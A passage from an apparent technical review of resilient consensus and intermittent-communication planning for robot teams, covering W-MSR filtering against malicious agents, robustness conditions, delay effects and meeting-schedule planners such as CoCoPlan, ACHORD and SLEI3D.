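| 2 | B–C | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | A–B | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| 4 | B–C | 7 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The gap between the highest and lowest values falls from 16 to 1.5 in four steps, although the network never connects all three robots at once. Here the robots approach 8, the average of their starting values, because the links work both ways and the weights are equal. In general, they settle on a weighted average in which some robots' starting values count more than others.

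Averaging also works fairly well under a partition. While the link is down, each side moves towards its own value, and when contact returns the two sides start moving towards each other again. They don't need to detect the separation or repair any records.

Dibaji and Ishii (2017), in *Resilient Consensus of Second-Order Agent Networks*, study robots that use the latest position they have for each neighbour, which may be up to *τ* steps old. If all the robots are honest, the network needs no more links than it would without delays. The robots don't have to know *τ*, but they converge more slowly when delays are longer.

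### One agent can move the whole group

Averaging relies on every agent following the rule. Suppose two honest robots hold the value 20, a third holds 50 and never changes it, and all three hear each other. The honest robots move to 30, then 36.7, then 41.1. Their distance from 50 shrinks by a third at each step, so after ten steps they hold about 49.5. The third robot does this without forging a message or lying about its value, and a sensor stuck at one reading would have the same effect.

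One such agent can still bring a larger group to any value it chooses, but doing so takes longer. *A Survey of Resilient Coordination for Cyber-Physical Systems Against Malicious Attacks* (Liao, Shi and colleagues, 2024) describes two kinds of defence. One is to identify the misbehaving agents and isolate them, which is difficult in a large network because each agent has to process a lot of information. The other is to have each agent ignore suspicious values without identifying which agents are misbehaving.

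### Discarding the extremes

The best-known rule for ignoring suspicious values is W-MSR, short for Weighted-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced. The designer first chooses *F*, the largest number of compromised neighbours an agent should withstand. Suppose *F* is 1, and an agent whose own value is 20 hears 10, 18, 22, 24 and 50 from its neighbours.

1. The agent sorts the values it has heard.
2. It discards the *F* largest of those above its own value. If there are fewer than *F* above its own, it discards all of them. Here it drops 50.
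3. It does the same with the values below its own, and drops 10.
4. It averages the remaining values with its own. The average of 18, 20, 22 and 24 is 21, so it moves to 21.

Plain averaging would have taken the agent's value to 24, mostly because of the 50. Under W-MSR, the agent drops both the 50 and the 10 because it can't tell whether the neighbours reporting them are compromised, and the 10 may well be an honest measurement. The agent always keeps its own value, which older versions of the rule could discard.

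This filter keeps honest agents within the range of honest values. Only compromised neighbours can send a value above every honest one, and there are at most *F* of them. Any such values are among the *F* highest that the agent hears, so it discards them all. It discards values below every honest one in the same way. The remaining values, and therefore their average, lie between the lowest and highest honest values. LeBlanc and colleagues point out that this is true on any network, however poorly connected. This safety property therefore holds even during a partition.

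Agreement is harder to guarantee because the filter also discards useful information. With *F* = 2, the agent in the example would discard 10, 18, 24 and 50, leaving only one neighbour's value. With *F* = 3, it would discard everything it heard and stay at 20. A higher *F* protects against more attackers, but the agent then needs more neighbours to make any progress towards agreement.

LeBlanc and colleagues compared the two methods in a simulation of 14 agents, where an attacker controlled the agent with the most links. Under plain averaging, the attacker prevented agreement and pushed the honest agents' values outside the range they started in. Under W-MSR with *F* = 1, the honest agents reached agreement and their values stayed within that range.

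### Why many separate routes are not enough

Engineers often measure how well a network withstands failures by its *connectivity*, the smallest number of agents whose removal would split it. If an agent knows the layout of the network, it can compare copies of a message that came by separate routes. LeBlanc and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a connectivity of 2*F* + 1 is then enough to withstand *F* compromised agents that send the same message to all their neighbours. But an agent running W-MSR can't make this comparison, because it sees only its neighbours' current values and knows nothing about routes.

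The counterexample has eight agents in two groups of four. Each agent hears the other three members of its own group and two members of the other group. The connectivity is 5, which would be enough for *F* = 2 if the agents could compare routes. Suppose one group starts at 10 and the other at 30. An agent at 10 hears three values of 10 and two of 30. With *F* = 2 it discards both 30s, so it stays at 10. The agents at 30 discard the 10s in the same way, so no agent ever changes its value, even though all eight are honest.

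What the group lacks is an agent with enough direct links to the other side. Three would do, because W-MSR can discard only two. The measure that LeBlanc and colleagues propose instead of connectivity, *r-robustness*, captures this:

- A set of agents is *r-reachable* if at least one member has at least *r* neighbours outside the set.
- A network is *r-robust* if, for every pair of non-empty sets with no members in common, at least one of the two is *r*-reachable.

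The network of eight agents is 2-robust but not 3-robust, since nobody in either group has three neighbours outside it.

One well-connected agent may not be enough if some agents are compromised, because it could be one of them. LeBlanc and colleagues show a 3-robust network in which each of two groups has only one member with three outside neighbours. If an attacker controls those two agents and holds their values still, the honest agents with *F* = 2 never agree. A stricter measure, *(r, s)-robustness*, therefore counts how many agents have enough outside links. For every pair of separate sets, at least one of these must be true:

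- every agent in the first set has at least *r* neighbours outside it;
- every agent in the second set has at least *r* neighbours outside it;
- the two sets together contain at least *s* agents with at least *r* neighbours outside their own set.

### How robust the network has to be

The condition for agreement depends on where the compromised agents are and how they can lie. In the *F-total* model, the whole group contains at most *F* compromised agents. In the *F-local* model, there may be more, but no honest agent has more than *F* among its neighbours. In this theory, a *malicious* agent can change its value arbitrarily but sends the same value to all its neighbours. This fits radio broadcasts and robots that observe each other's positions with their own sensors. A *Byzantine* agent can send each neighbour a different value, which is possible when messages go to one recipient at a time.

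These are the conditions for W-MSR on a fixed network where all agents update together.

| Compromised agents | Condition for agreement |
|---|---|
| Malicious, *F*-total | (*F* + 1, *F* + 1)-robust: necessary and sufficient |
| Malicious, *F*-local | (2*F* + 1)-robust: sufficient; (*F* + 1)-robust: necessary |
| Byzantine, *F*-total or *F*-local | the honest agents' own network is (*F* + 1)-robust: necessary and sufficient |

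Nitin Vaidya, Lewis Tseng and Guanfeng Liang first proved the *F*-total Byzantine result in 2012, and LeBlanc and colleagues restated it in terms of robustness and extended it. A designer can't check the Byzantine condition directly without knowing which agents are honest. But if the whole network is (2*F* + 1)-robust, the honest part is (*F* + 1)-robust no matter which agents are compromised.

The proof for the *F*-total malicious case tracks the highest and lowest honest values. The filter ensures that the highest never rises and the lowest never falls. Suppose they approached two different limits. Then the set of agents near the top and the set near the bottom would not overlap. Because the network is (*F* + 1, *F* + 1)-robust, some honest agent in one of these sets has at least *F* + 1 neighbours outside its own set. It can discard at most *F* of their values, so it must use at least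 one, which moves it away from the extreme by at least a fixed fraction of the distance. Repeating the argument shows that one of the sets has no honest agents left after a finite number of steps, which contradicts the supposed limit.

*Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks* (Tekriwal, Tachna-Fram and colleagues, 2022) checked this theorem with Coq, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows. The theorem holds, but the original proof had gaps. It used only one of the three alternatives in the definition of (*r*, *s*)-robustness and left the other two to the reader. It also did not define the weights for compromised agents, although the definition of misbehaviour depends on them.

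The wording of the theorem was also ambiguous. The correct reading is that the agents agree under every possible attack if and only if the network is robust. The wording could also be read as applying this equivalence to each attack separately, which is false because agents on a network that is not robust may still agree if the attack is weak. The computer-checked proof covers a fixed network with *F*-total malicious agents, but not Byzantine agents or changing links.

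The conditions also determine how large a group has to be. No network of *n* agents can be more than ⌈*n*/2⌉-robust (*n*/2, rounded up), and a network in which everyone hears everyone reaches that maximum. Such a group can therefore withstand *F* malicious agents if it has at least 2*F* + 1 members. If the compromised agents are Byzantine, the *n* − *F* honest ones must form an (*F* + 1)-robust network by themselves, which requires *n* ≥ 3*F* + 1, the same bound as for Byzantine generals. The seven hospital robots are just enough to withstand their two compromised members, as long as all seven hear each other.

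Checking whether a large network is robust is difficult because the definition covers every pair of separate sets of agents, and the number of pairs grows exponentially with the number of agents. Building a robust network is easier because, as LeBlanc and colleagues prove, an (*r*, *s*)-robust network stays (*r*, *s*)-robust when a new agent joins if that agent hears at least *r* + *s* − 1 existing members. Tolerating two malicious agents requires (3, 3)-robustness, so each new agent needs five links. They also show that if every agent loses up to *k* incoming links, *r* falls by at most *k*. A designer who expects each agent to lose one link at a time can therefore build the network with *r* one higher than the theorem requires.

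### Links that come and go

Such a margin can't cover a partition. If two groups have no working links between them, no agent in either has a neighbour outside its own group, so the network is not even 1-robust. The filter still keeps honest agents within the safe range, but the two groups can't agree until contact returns.

W-MSR can tolerate long periods of poor contact if good contact returns regularly. LeBlanc and colleagues prove that malicious agents can't prevent agreement if the network is (*F* + 1, *F* + 1)-robust at least once in every fixed number of steps. In their 14-agent simulation, they removed about half the links in nine out of every ten steps, and the honest agents still agreed, but more slowly.

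This condition is much stricter than the one for plain averaging, because enough links have to work at the same moment. Suppose *F* is 1 and a robot holding the value 20 waits by a doorway. Three honest robots, each holding 30, pass one after another, and the waiting robot hears only one at a time. Each time, it discards the 30 because that is the only value above its own, so it would stay at 20 however many robots passed.

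The waiting robot could solve this by remembering what it heard. In a variant called SW-MSR (sliding-window MSR), which David Saldaña and colleagues introduced in 2017, agents also use values received over the last *T* steps. With a window of three steps, the robot has three values of 30 after the third robot passes. It discards one and moves to 26.7, the average of 20, 30 and 30. The links then have to be robust only when pooled over each window, as in the classical results on averaging. Dibaji and Ishii prove for their own robots that the honest ones agree if the links pooled over every window of a fixed length make a (2*f* + 1)-robust network, where *f* is their symbol for *F*. This holds for both *f*-total and *f*-local malicious robots.

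The window has to be at least as long as the gaps in contact. A longer window allows for longer gaps, but the agents act on older values. A moving robot will also meet more neighbours over a long window, and more of them may be compromised. If the list it filters contains values from more than *F* compromised robots, some false values can get through the filter.

### What an attacker gains from old values

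Delays cause few problems among honest agents, but they help an attacker. A malicious robot broadcasts only one position at a time, but if its neighbours receive the broadcasts with different delays, they can see it in different places at once. This gives it much of the power of a Byzantine robot, which can send different messages to different neighbours at the same moment.

Dibaji and Ishii give an example in which the malicious robots switch between positions *a* and *b* at every step. One group of honest robots starts at *a*, and the rest start elsewhere. The delays alternate so that the group at *a* always sees the malicious robots at *a*. The few honest robots it sees elsewhere look like extremes, so it ignores them and never moves. The network in this example is (*f* + 1, *f* + 1)-robust, which would have been enough for agreement without delays.

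To rule out such attacks, Dibaji and Ishii require a (2*f* + 1)-robust network. For *f* = 2, the requirement rises from (3, 3)-robust to 5-robust. Since a network of *n* agents can be at most ⌈*n*/2⌉-robust, the smallest possible group grows from five to nine. The seven hospital robots could not meet this condition even if they all heard each other all the time, so the theorem gives them no guarantee. They might still succeed, because the condition is sufficient but not always necessary.

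The robots in this study have momentum, so they can't jump straight to an average. Each accelerates towards the neighbours whose positions it has kept and brakes in proportion to its speed. The range in which the honest robots are certain to stay is therefore wider than the range of their starting positions, because it also allows for their initial speeds and the old positions still in circulation at the start.

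Compromised robots may also send nothing. Dibaji and Ishii suggest that a robot that hears nothing from *m* neighbours could discard 2(*f* − *m*) values instead of 2*f*. But this is safe only if the silent neighbours are the compromised ones. When contact is intermittent, they may be honest robots behind a wall, and the robot would be discarding fewer values while all its compromised neighbours were still sending.

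### When only part of the group can agree

All these theorems apply to networks that are robust enough as a whole, so they don't cover what happens to the well-connected agents if a few others have too few links. *Partial Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus in Time-Varying Graphs* (Lee and Panagou, 2025) addresses this for groups in which leaders send out a reference value, such as a speed, and followers try to match it. The followers can't tell which agents are leaders, and leaders may be compromised too.

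In the BP-MSR method, each follower first checks whether it has enough links to take part. At the start of each time step, only the leaders count as active. A follower becomes active once it hears from at least 2*F* + 1 active neighbours, and can then help activate others. With *F* = 1 and three leaders, a follower that hears all three becomes active at once. If a second follower hears the first and two leaders, it becomes active in the next round. After the last round, the active followers exchange values and apply W-MSR. The others keep their old values and send nothing, so they can't hinder the active ones.

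Lee and Panagou prove that if the leaders' value eventually stays constant, every follower that is active again and again will converge to it. The other followers may not, but they stay within the range of honest values. Their simulation had three honest leaders, six honest followers and one attacker, and alternated between two networks that were each too weak for the usual guarantees. The followers did not track the leaders under W-MSR or SW-MSR. Under BP-MSR, three of the six tracked the leaders, and the other three stayed within the range of honest values.

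An attacker can still influence who takes part. In a second simulation with three alternating networks, three followers converged when the attacker always claimed to be inactive, and five when it always claimed to be active. The method can also need as many rounds of messages per time step as there are followers, and these rounds must be synchronised. That is hard to achieve on a network that is already losing messages, and the simulations did not include message loss within those rounds.

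A follower that stays inactive can at least detect that it has too few links, so it could warn an operator or move closer to the others. Under ordinary W-MSR, a robot that has stopped moving can't tell whether the group has agreed or it is discarding everything it receives.

### Moving to keep enough neighbours

Robots can also prevent the network from becoming too weak, because their links depend on where they are. In *Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks* (Lee and Panagou, 2025), robots do this by counting their neighbours. The study proves that *n* robots, of which at most *F* are malicious, will agree under W-MSR if every honest one always has at least

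*F* + ⌊*n*/2⌋

neighbours, where ⌊*n*/2⌋ is *n*/2 rounded down. Of any two separate sets of robots, the smaller has at most ⌊*n*/2⌋ members. An honest robot in it can have at most ⌊*n*/2⌋ − 1 neighbours inside the set, so at least *F* + 1 of its neighbours are outside, and it can't discard them all. Each robot can check this number itself, whereas computing (*r*, *s*)-robustness exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on every large network.

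A controller then changes each robot's intended movement as little as possible while keeping its number of neighbours above the threshold and avoiding collisions. In a simulation, 11 robots with a radio range of three metres were told to leave in four different directions. Two of them were malicious, so each honest robot had to keep at least 2 + 5 = 7 neighbours. The robots spread out until going further would have broken this rule, then stopped. When the malicious robots under-reported their links, the others stayed closer together to help them. When the malicious robots over-reported their links, the group spread out further, and one malicious robot ended up with fewer than seven neighbours. The honest robots agreed in every case.

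The guarantee assumes that malicious robots send false messages but move normally. The proof doesn't cover an attacker that could also drive a robot away or use it to block the others. The rule also restricts movement, since each robot has to stay within range of seven of the other ten. With *F* = 2, each of the seven hospital robots must stay within range of five of the other six, so they could never divide their work between two wings that are out of radio contact. Robots searching a large area would lose much of the advantage of working as a team.

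*Maintaining Strong r-Robustness in Reconfigurable Multi-Robot Networks using Control Barrier Functions* (Lee and Panagou, 2024) presents an earlier controller for groups with leaders, which makes fewer demands on each robot. It keeps enough links for information to spread from the leaders to every follower, using the same kind of activation rounds as BP-MSR. The robots can rearrange themselves as they move, for example to get through a narrow corridor, as long as their layout stays sufficiently robust. Lee and Panagou tested the controller on real robots and in simulation. But it requires more information, because its calculation uses the positions of all the robots, which are hard to obtain reliably if some members lie or are out of contact.

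### When the honest range is not safe

Even when all the conditions hold, the guarantee only limits the range in which the group ends up, and an attacker can still choose the value within it. In the 14-agent simulation, the honest agents started with values between 0 and 1. LeBlanc and colleagues note that the compromised agent could have brought them to any value in that interval by starting at that value and never changing it. This does little harm if honest thermometers read between 20.1 and 20.4 degrees, but if honest robots propose meeting points at opposite ends of a building, the attacker can choose almost any place in between.

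Every value in the range therefore has to be safe, not just the honest agents' own values. Suppose some drones plan to fly under a bridge at 10 metres and others over it at 50. Either height is safe, but if they agree on 30 metres they hit the bridge. Plain averaging could also bring them to 30 metres, even without an attacker.

Robots that filter each coordinate of a map position separately can also accept a point far from any honest robot. Suppose the honest robots are spread along a diagonal corridor from (0, 0) to (10, 10). The filter would accept (10, 0) because each coordinate is within the honest range, even though the point is far from the corridor.

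Many decisions have no middle value. If half the robots propose taking a patient to the operating theatre and half to the X-ray room, no average of the two is useful. Numbering the rooms wouldn't help, because the result would depend on the order in which they were numbered. Most messages between language-model agents have no middle value either, except where they contain a number that a filter can sort. For choices like these, a group still needs a rule that picks one of the proposals, and its members have to exchange enough votes to apply it.

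## How do robot teams plan their work around gaps in contact?

Voting and filtered averaging work best when each robot is in touch with many others, but most jobs for a robot team require the robots to spread out. Robots searching a mine or inspecting a row of buildings soon move out of radio range of one another. Designers can require the robots to stay connected, plan when and where they will meet, or let them exchange information whenever they happen to come within range.

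### Staying connected, meeting by plan or relying on chance

A team that is always connected gets its messages through quickly but can't cover much ground. If each radio reaches 100 metres along a tunnel, six robots can form a chain stretching 600 metres from their base, but then none of them can go any further. If the third robot breaks down, the three beyond it are cut off. Kantaros, Guo and Zavlanos (2017), in *Temporal Logic Task Planning and Intermittent Connectivity Control of Mobile Robot Networks*, argue that requiring constant contact restricts every movement, which often stops robots from finishing their tasks, and that wireless signals are so unpredictable that constant contact is often impossible to guarantee.

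Robots that rely on chance encounters can go wherever their work requires, and no robot's plan fails because another did not turn up. But information can take any length of time to arrive, and the team can't share out new jobs until the right robots happen to meet. *CoCoPlan* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated ten robots that coordinated only during chance encounters. In a set of tunnels, they completed 30 tasks on average, compared with 99 for robots that planned their meetings, even though the chance group made contact about 13 times as often. Some of that gap comes from the planned group's better task planning, because robots in the chance group took on any job they could do.

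With planned meetings, robots work out of range most of the time and come back into contact as agreed. News arrives late, but the delay has a known limit as long as every robot turns up as planned. The meetings require extra travel and waiting.

### A timetable of meetings

Kantaros and colleagues plan for robots that can exchange data only when they are in the same place. Their method has four steps:

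1. The designer divides the robots into overlapping sub-teams. Every robot belongs to at least one, and some belong to several. The overlaps have to link all the sub-teams together, directly or through others, because the shared robots carry news from one sub-team to the next.
2. Before they set out, while they are still in contact, the robots draw up a repeating timetable. Two sub-teams that share a robot never get the same slot, since that robot can't be in two places at once.
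3. Each robot plans a route that completes its own tasks and passes through the meeting places in the order of the timetable.
4. Whenever a sub-team meets, its members share what they have collected and choose the place for their next meeting that keeps their total travel shortest.

In the smallest example there are three robots, and each pair of them forms a sub-team.

| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 |
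|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | meets 2 | meets 3 | free |
| Robot 2 | meets 1 | free | meets 3 |
| Robot 3 | free | meets 1 | meets 2 |

Kantaros and colleagues prove that a timetable never needs more than

*ℓ* = max *d_m* + 1

slots, where *d_m* is the number of other sub-teams that share a robot with sub-team *m*. When a sub-team picks its slot, those others have taken at most *d_m* of them, so at least one is left. The length of the timetable therefore depends on how much the sub-teams overlap and not on the size of the fleet. A hundred robots in a line, each paired with its neighbours, need no more than three slots.

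The method guarantees that every sub-team meets "infinitely often", so there is always another meeting to come. This liveness property does not by itself limit the time between meetings. The slots fix only the order of the meetings, and a robot that arrives early waits for the others. Kantaros and colleagues tested the method in simulation. *Distributed State Estimation Using Intermittently Connected Robot Networks* (2018) presents a related method that no longer requires a sub-team to gather at a single point.

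### Robots with limited storage

A robot that collects data may have to meet another robot to hand it over before its storage is full. *Multi-Robot Data Gathering Under Buffer Constraints and Intermittent Communication* (Guo and Zavlanos, 2017) divides the work between source robots, which gather data, and relay robots, which collect it from them and upload it to a data centre.

A source robot searches its own plan for the first task that would overfill its storage. Suppose it can hold five units of data, and its next four tasks produce 2, 1, 2 and 2 units. The first three tasks fill it, so it has to meet a relay before the fourth. It sends the relay its route from the third task to the fourth, and when it expects to reach each point. The relay replies with the point on that route with the least waiting. The two robots then separate, and when they meet again they transfer the data and arrange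 their next meeting in the same way. Guo and Zavlanos prove that no source robot's storage ever overflows if each one starts in contact with at least one relay.

Data storage is cheap, so real robots may rarely fill theirs. But a designer can set a low storage limit to make robots deliver urgent data more often.

The plan also lets robots use chance encounters. A source robot that passes another relay hands over its data and arranges a further meeting. Two relays that come within range can swap appointments, which in one example cut the total waiting time from 43.3 seconds to 12.1.

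### How old the news gets

Suppose robots A and C work at opposite ends of a mine, and robot B travels between them. A and B meet at minutes 0, 20 and 40, and B and C meet at minutes 10, 30 and 50.

At minute 10, C receives A's information from minute 0, so it is 10 minutes old. C gets no update until minute 30, when that information is 30 minutes old. B then delivers A's information from minute 20, and the age drops back to 10 minutes. After C first meets B, its information about A is always between 10 and 30 minutes old.

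If the meetings repeat every *T* minutes and B takes *d* minutes to get from A to C, C's news of A is between *d* and *d* + *T* minutes old. Changing the timetable can make one robot's news fresher and another's older. If B met C at minutes 5, 25 and 45 instead, C's news of A would be between 5 and 25 minutes old, but A's news of C would be between 15 and 35 minutes old, because B would take 15 minutes to get back to A.

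Each further handover adds to the delay. If C passes the news to a fourth robot, D, at minutes 20, 40 and 60, D's information about A is between 20 and 40 minutes old. The robots can work out these limits before they separate, so C can allow for the possibility that A moved on half an hour ago.

### When a robot misses a meeting

If A does not appear at minute 20 and B leaves without it, B has no new information from A to give C at minute 30. C's latest news from A still dates from minute 0, and it is 50 minutes old when B returns at minute 50. One missed meeting therefore raises the maximum age of the news by a full round of 20 minutes.

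B could wait for A instead. If A arrives six minutes late and B needs four minutes to reach C, B still gets there on time, at minute 30. If the trip takes eight minutes, C has to wait until minute 34. Under Guo and Zavlanos's method, this delay does not carry over into later rounds, because the robots schedule each new meeting from the time they actually met.

Waiting without a limit is dangerous, however. If A has broken down, B waits for it forever, and C waits forever for B. The same happens if a robot skips a meeting it no longer needs, because it is out of range and can't tell its partner. Guo and Zavlanos therefore require robots to keep every appointment, even with nothing to deliver, and set a maximum waiting time to handle breakdowns. After that time, a robot treats the meeting as cancelled and carries on. If the limit is too short, B may leave just before A arrives, and if it is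 too long, one broken robot delays everyone else.

Carrying on is harder when the missing robot is a relay. A source robot with full storage can't do its next task, so it goes straight to its next appointment with a different relay. If it has no such appointment, it has to wait until another relay happens to pass.

The overlap between sub-teams also determines how much damage one breakdown does. *Simultaneous Intermittent Communication Control and Path Optimization in Networks of Mobile Robots* (2016) uses an example with five robots in the sub-teams {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {3, 4}, {2, 4, 5} and {1, 5}. If every member has to be present for a meeting to count, losing robot 2 stops three of the five sub-teams. The remaining two, {3, 4} and {1, 5}, have no robot in common, so no information can pass between them. With a time limit on waiting, robots 4 and 5 eventually exchange their data without robot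 2, and information can again travel between all four working robots.

### Building a network underground

A timetable of this kind requires meeting places that the robots already know they can reach, and robots entering an unmapped cave have none. Robots faced this problem in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground exploration competition run by the US defence department's research agency. *ACHORD* (Saboia, Clark and colleagues, 2022) describes the communication system of one entrant, Team CoSTAR, whose robots had to explore the course and report what they found to a fixed base station. The robots built a radio network as they advanced, explored beyond it, and came back into range when they had enough to report, rather than scheduling meetings with each other.

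The system has three main layers:

- *Relay radios.* A robot can carry up to six radios and drop them along its way. It monitors its route back to the base and drops a radio when the weakest link on that route becomes too weak. It also marks the intended spot on a shared map, so that other robots don't waste a radio on the same area.
- *Message priorities.* Warnings between robots on a collision course have to arrive fast. A report of a target object has to arrive, even if it is late. Status reports and map updates have to arrive in the right order. Except for the urgent warnings, a robot keeps every message in a queue until the receiver has acknowledged it.
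- *Return to contact.* When more than 300 kilobytes are waiting in the queue, the robot stops exploring and heads for the nearest place with a strong signal. It resumes exploring as soon as the queue falls below 200 kilobytes. If the queue has not shrunk after 60 seconds at that place, the network may be congested, so the robot moves closer to the base.

The team tested the system in a limestone mine in Kentucky, where columns of rock 20 metres thick blocked the signals, and then used it on the three days of the competition finals. The robots were four-legged Spots and wheeled Huskies.

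| | Mine | Finals, day 1 | Finals, day 2 | Finals, day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring robots | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Exploration time (minutes) | 60 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Radios dropped | 13 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Longest time a robot could not deliver data (seconds) | 813 | 49 | 1,058 | 98 |
| Greatest distance from base while connected (metres) | 173 | 70 | 86 | 68 |
| Connected time of the best-connected robot (minutes) | 16 | 14 | 20 | 47 |
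| Peak data rate to base (megabits per second) | 12.4 | 14.4 | 17.1 | 20.3 |

On the second day, one robot could not deliver data for more than half of the run. A robot that explores beyond the network has to lose contact, so Saboia and colleagues don't count such gaps as failures in themselves. They conclude that long gaps are acceptable if the robots can reliably decide for themselves when to return. With a larger network, the robots can be simpler because a human supervisor can step in more often.

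A robot can also break down before it gets back into range. Once, a robot got stuck out of contact, and another robot that came near it collected its data and passed them on. The data would otherwise have been lost.

The evidence for individual parts of the system is weaker. On the first day of the finals, reports of target objects had to arrive in order. Long queues built up, and the network became congested even after robots had reconnected. On the second day the team dropped the ordering requirement, and the queues were much shorter. But that run also used two fewer robots and five more relay radios, so the software change may explain only part of the improvement. The trials are good evidence that the system works on real robots with real radios. The team did not try planned meetings on the same course, so the trials don't show how the two approaches compare.

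### Planning tasks and meetings together

Two planners published in 2026 choose tasks and meetings at the same time. CoCoPlan brings the whole team into contact at once. The robots don't have to gather in one spot, but only to take up positions from which their radios form a connected network. They pool the tasks they have discovered, and one designated robot then plans everyone's work up to the next meeting. It looks for the plan with the highest value of

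(tasks finished before the next meeting) / (time until the next meeting).

Suppose the robots could finish six tasks and meet again after 40 seconds, a rate of 0.15 tasks per second. Adding a seventh task would delay the meeting to 50 seconds and lower the rate to 0.14, so the planner leaves that task for later. A long interval can still be worthwhile if there is enough known work to fill it.

Zhang and colleagues compared CoCoPlan with six other strategies, some with more than one setting. They used ten simulated robots in tunnels and in caves, with three trials in each. These are the average results for CoCoPlan and five of the alternatives.

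| When the robots communicate | Tasks finished, tunnels | Tasks finished, caves | Contacts per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoPlan | 99.0 | 98.7 | 13–14 |
| When ten new tasks have built up | 95.3 | 95.7 | 12 |
| Every 35 seconds | 96.0 | 83.7 | 18–21 |
| At one fixed place | 89.7 | 96.7 | 9–10 |
| With fixed partners, who pass news along | 52.3 | 49.0 | 7 |
| By chance | 30.0 | 57.7 | 166–167 |

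Zhang and colleagues report that CoCoPlan increased completed tasks by 22.4%, but the best alternative in each setting was only two or three tasks behind. A simple rule of meeting after ten new tasks came within four tasks of CoCoPlan in both settings. The large gap in completed tasks was between strategies that gather the whole team and the two that spread news from robot to robot. CoCoPlan's clearer advantage is that its results varied much less from trial to trial, although three trials are few for judging this.

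In a larger simulation, 100 robots completed 160 tasks in 198 seconds with six meetings. At each meeting, every robot waits until the last one is in position, so one broken robot could hold up the other 99 unless the designer adds a time limit.

The hardware tests were much smaller. Four ground robots, communicating over their own radio units, completed 11 tasks in an office in 537 seconds with five meetings. Two drones and four ground robots completed 12 tasks in a mock disaster in 248 seconds. These runs show that the planner works outside a simulator, but its gains over other methods were measured only in simulation.

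In *SLEI3D*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use smaller meetings at two levels to coordinate robots that look for features such as cracks on buildings. Explorers map a building and mark places that need a closer look, and each has a group of inspectors that take the close-up images. A mobile ground station collects the results. In a simulation with four explorers and eight inspectors, an explorer met some of its inspectors every 6.8 seconds on average, while the station met an explorer about every 41 seconds.

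At each meeting, the station and the explorer agree on the next one. The explorer proposes a time based on its estimate of when it will finish its building. If it has mapped a quarter of the building in 60 seconds and has no inspection results yet, it estimates that the whole building will take 240 seconds. On the way to a meeting, it explores as much as it can without arriving late.

The rules for missed meetings depend on who is missing. The station waits 10 seconds for an explorer, then assumes it has failed and moves on. An explorer gives a missing inspector a second chance before removing it from the group. But explorers wait indefinitely for the station, so if the only station broke down, they would all eventually stop.

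Chen and colleagues tested these rules by making simulated robots fail. When one of two explorers broke down, the station detected the failure at their next appointment. The failed explorer had not delivered its latest results, so the other group had to inspect that building again from the start. The mission took 1,215 seconds instead of 788. In another test, two of three inspectors failed and the mission took 1,380 seconds instead of 1,006.

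On a site with two explorers and four inspectors, SLEI3D finished in 744 seconds on average, while the fastest of six alternatives took 933. An earlier method called CARIC took 1,009 seconds but completed more of the work, 97.6% compared with 94.0% for SLEI3D. On the larger site with four explorers, a method based on machine learning was slightly faster than SLEI3D, at 1,648 seconds compared with 1,699, but completed only 77.8% of the work, compared with 96.7% for SLEI3D. Chen and colleagues ran each method three times per site and had to adapt several of them to the task, in some cases by adding parts of SLEI3D.

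The most informative test of SLEI3D's meeting planning compares it with a version in which the station stays in place and the explorers return to it at fixed intervals. Letting the station travel to agreed meetings cut mission time by 21% on the smaller site and 31% on the larger one, with similar completion rates.

The largest simulation had 48 robots and a ground station. The hardware test had two explorers, four inspectors and a station in an arena five metres square, where the robots found nine printed cracks in 200 seconds. An external camera system tracked the robots' positions, and a central computer enforced communication ranges of 20 to 40 centimetres. The test therefore covers flight, timing and image recognition, but not how real radio signals behave over distance.

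### Known places and honest robots

Most of these planners need advance information about where robots can go and where they can communicate from. Kantaros and colleagues give the robots a list of locations and the paths between them, and Guo and Zavlanos give them a map of the obstacles and a fixed radio range. CoCoPlan handles unexpected tasks, but it relies on a formula that predicts signal quality from distance and intervening obstacles. SLEI3D normally starts with the outlines of the buildings. Without them, a simulated mission took 4,000 seconds instead of 1,832. ACHORD depends least on advance information because its robots measure signal strength as they go, though they also use a formula to update old measurements.

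The planners also treat every robot as honest. In the three-robot example, everything C knows about A comes through B. If B were compromised, it could invent A's reports, and C would have nothing to compare them with. A compromised robot could also arrive just before every time limit, slowing the team without ever counting as failed. Waiting rules are designed for late or broken robots, so a team that expects dishonest members needs separate methods to find them.

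## What should an agent do while it is cut off?

Robots with a planned meeting know roughly when they will be back in contact. If a link fails without warning, an agent doesn't know how long the gap will last, and it has only its last instruction and its own sensor readings to go on. It needs to know how long that instruction stays safe to follow and what to do after that.

### How long the last command stays safe

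*Safe Open-Loop Strategies for Handling Intermittent Communications in Multi-Robot Systems* (Mayya and Egerstedt, 2017) studies robots that can't sense obstacles or make decisions. A central computer tracks their positions and sends each one a new velocity at short, regular intervals. On the Robotarium, a set of robots at Georgia Tech that outside researchers can use remotely, stopping whenever a command failed to arrive made the robots move jerkily and disrupted experiments.

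Mayya and Egerstedt instead attach a time limit, the *safe time horizon*, to every command. Until it runs out, the robot can keep following the command with no risk of hitting another robot. The central computer calculates it as follows:

1. It works out the path the robot would take if no further command arrived. At a constant speed and turning rate, this is a straight line or part of a circle.
2. For each nearby robot, it works out the *reachable set*, which contains every position that robot could have reached by a given moment, whatever it does.
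3. It finds how long the first robot's path stays outside each of these sets. The shortest of these times is the horizon, up to a preset maximum *L*.

If *Z_i(μ)* is where robot *i* will be *μ* seconds after its last command, and *R_j(μ)* is the set of places robot *j* could be by then, the horizon is the longest time *s_i* ≤ *L* for which

*Z_i(μ) ∉ R_j(μ)* for every nearby robot *j* and every *μ* from 0 to *s_i*.

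Suppose robots A and B are 10 metres apart and neither can exceed 1 metre per second. A is driving straight towards B at full speed when it loses contact. After *t* seconds, A has moved *t* metres, and B could be anywhere within *t* metres of where it was. A collision first becomes possible when 10 − *t* = *t*, so A's horizon is 5 seconds. At half speed, it would be 6.7 seconds. If A were driving directly away at full speed, B could never catch up, and the horizon would be the preset maximum.

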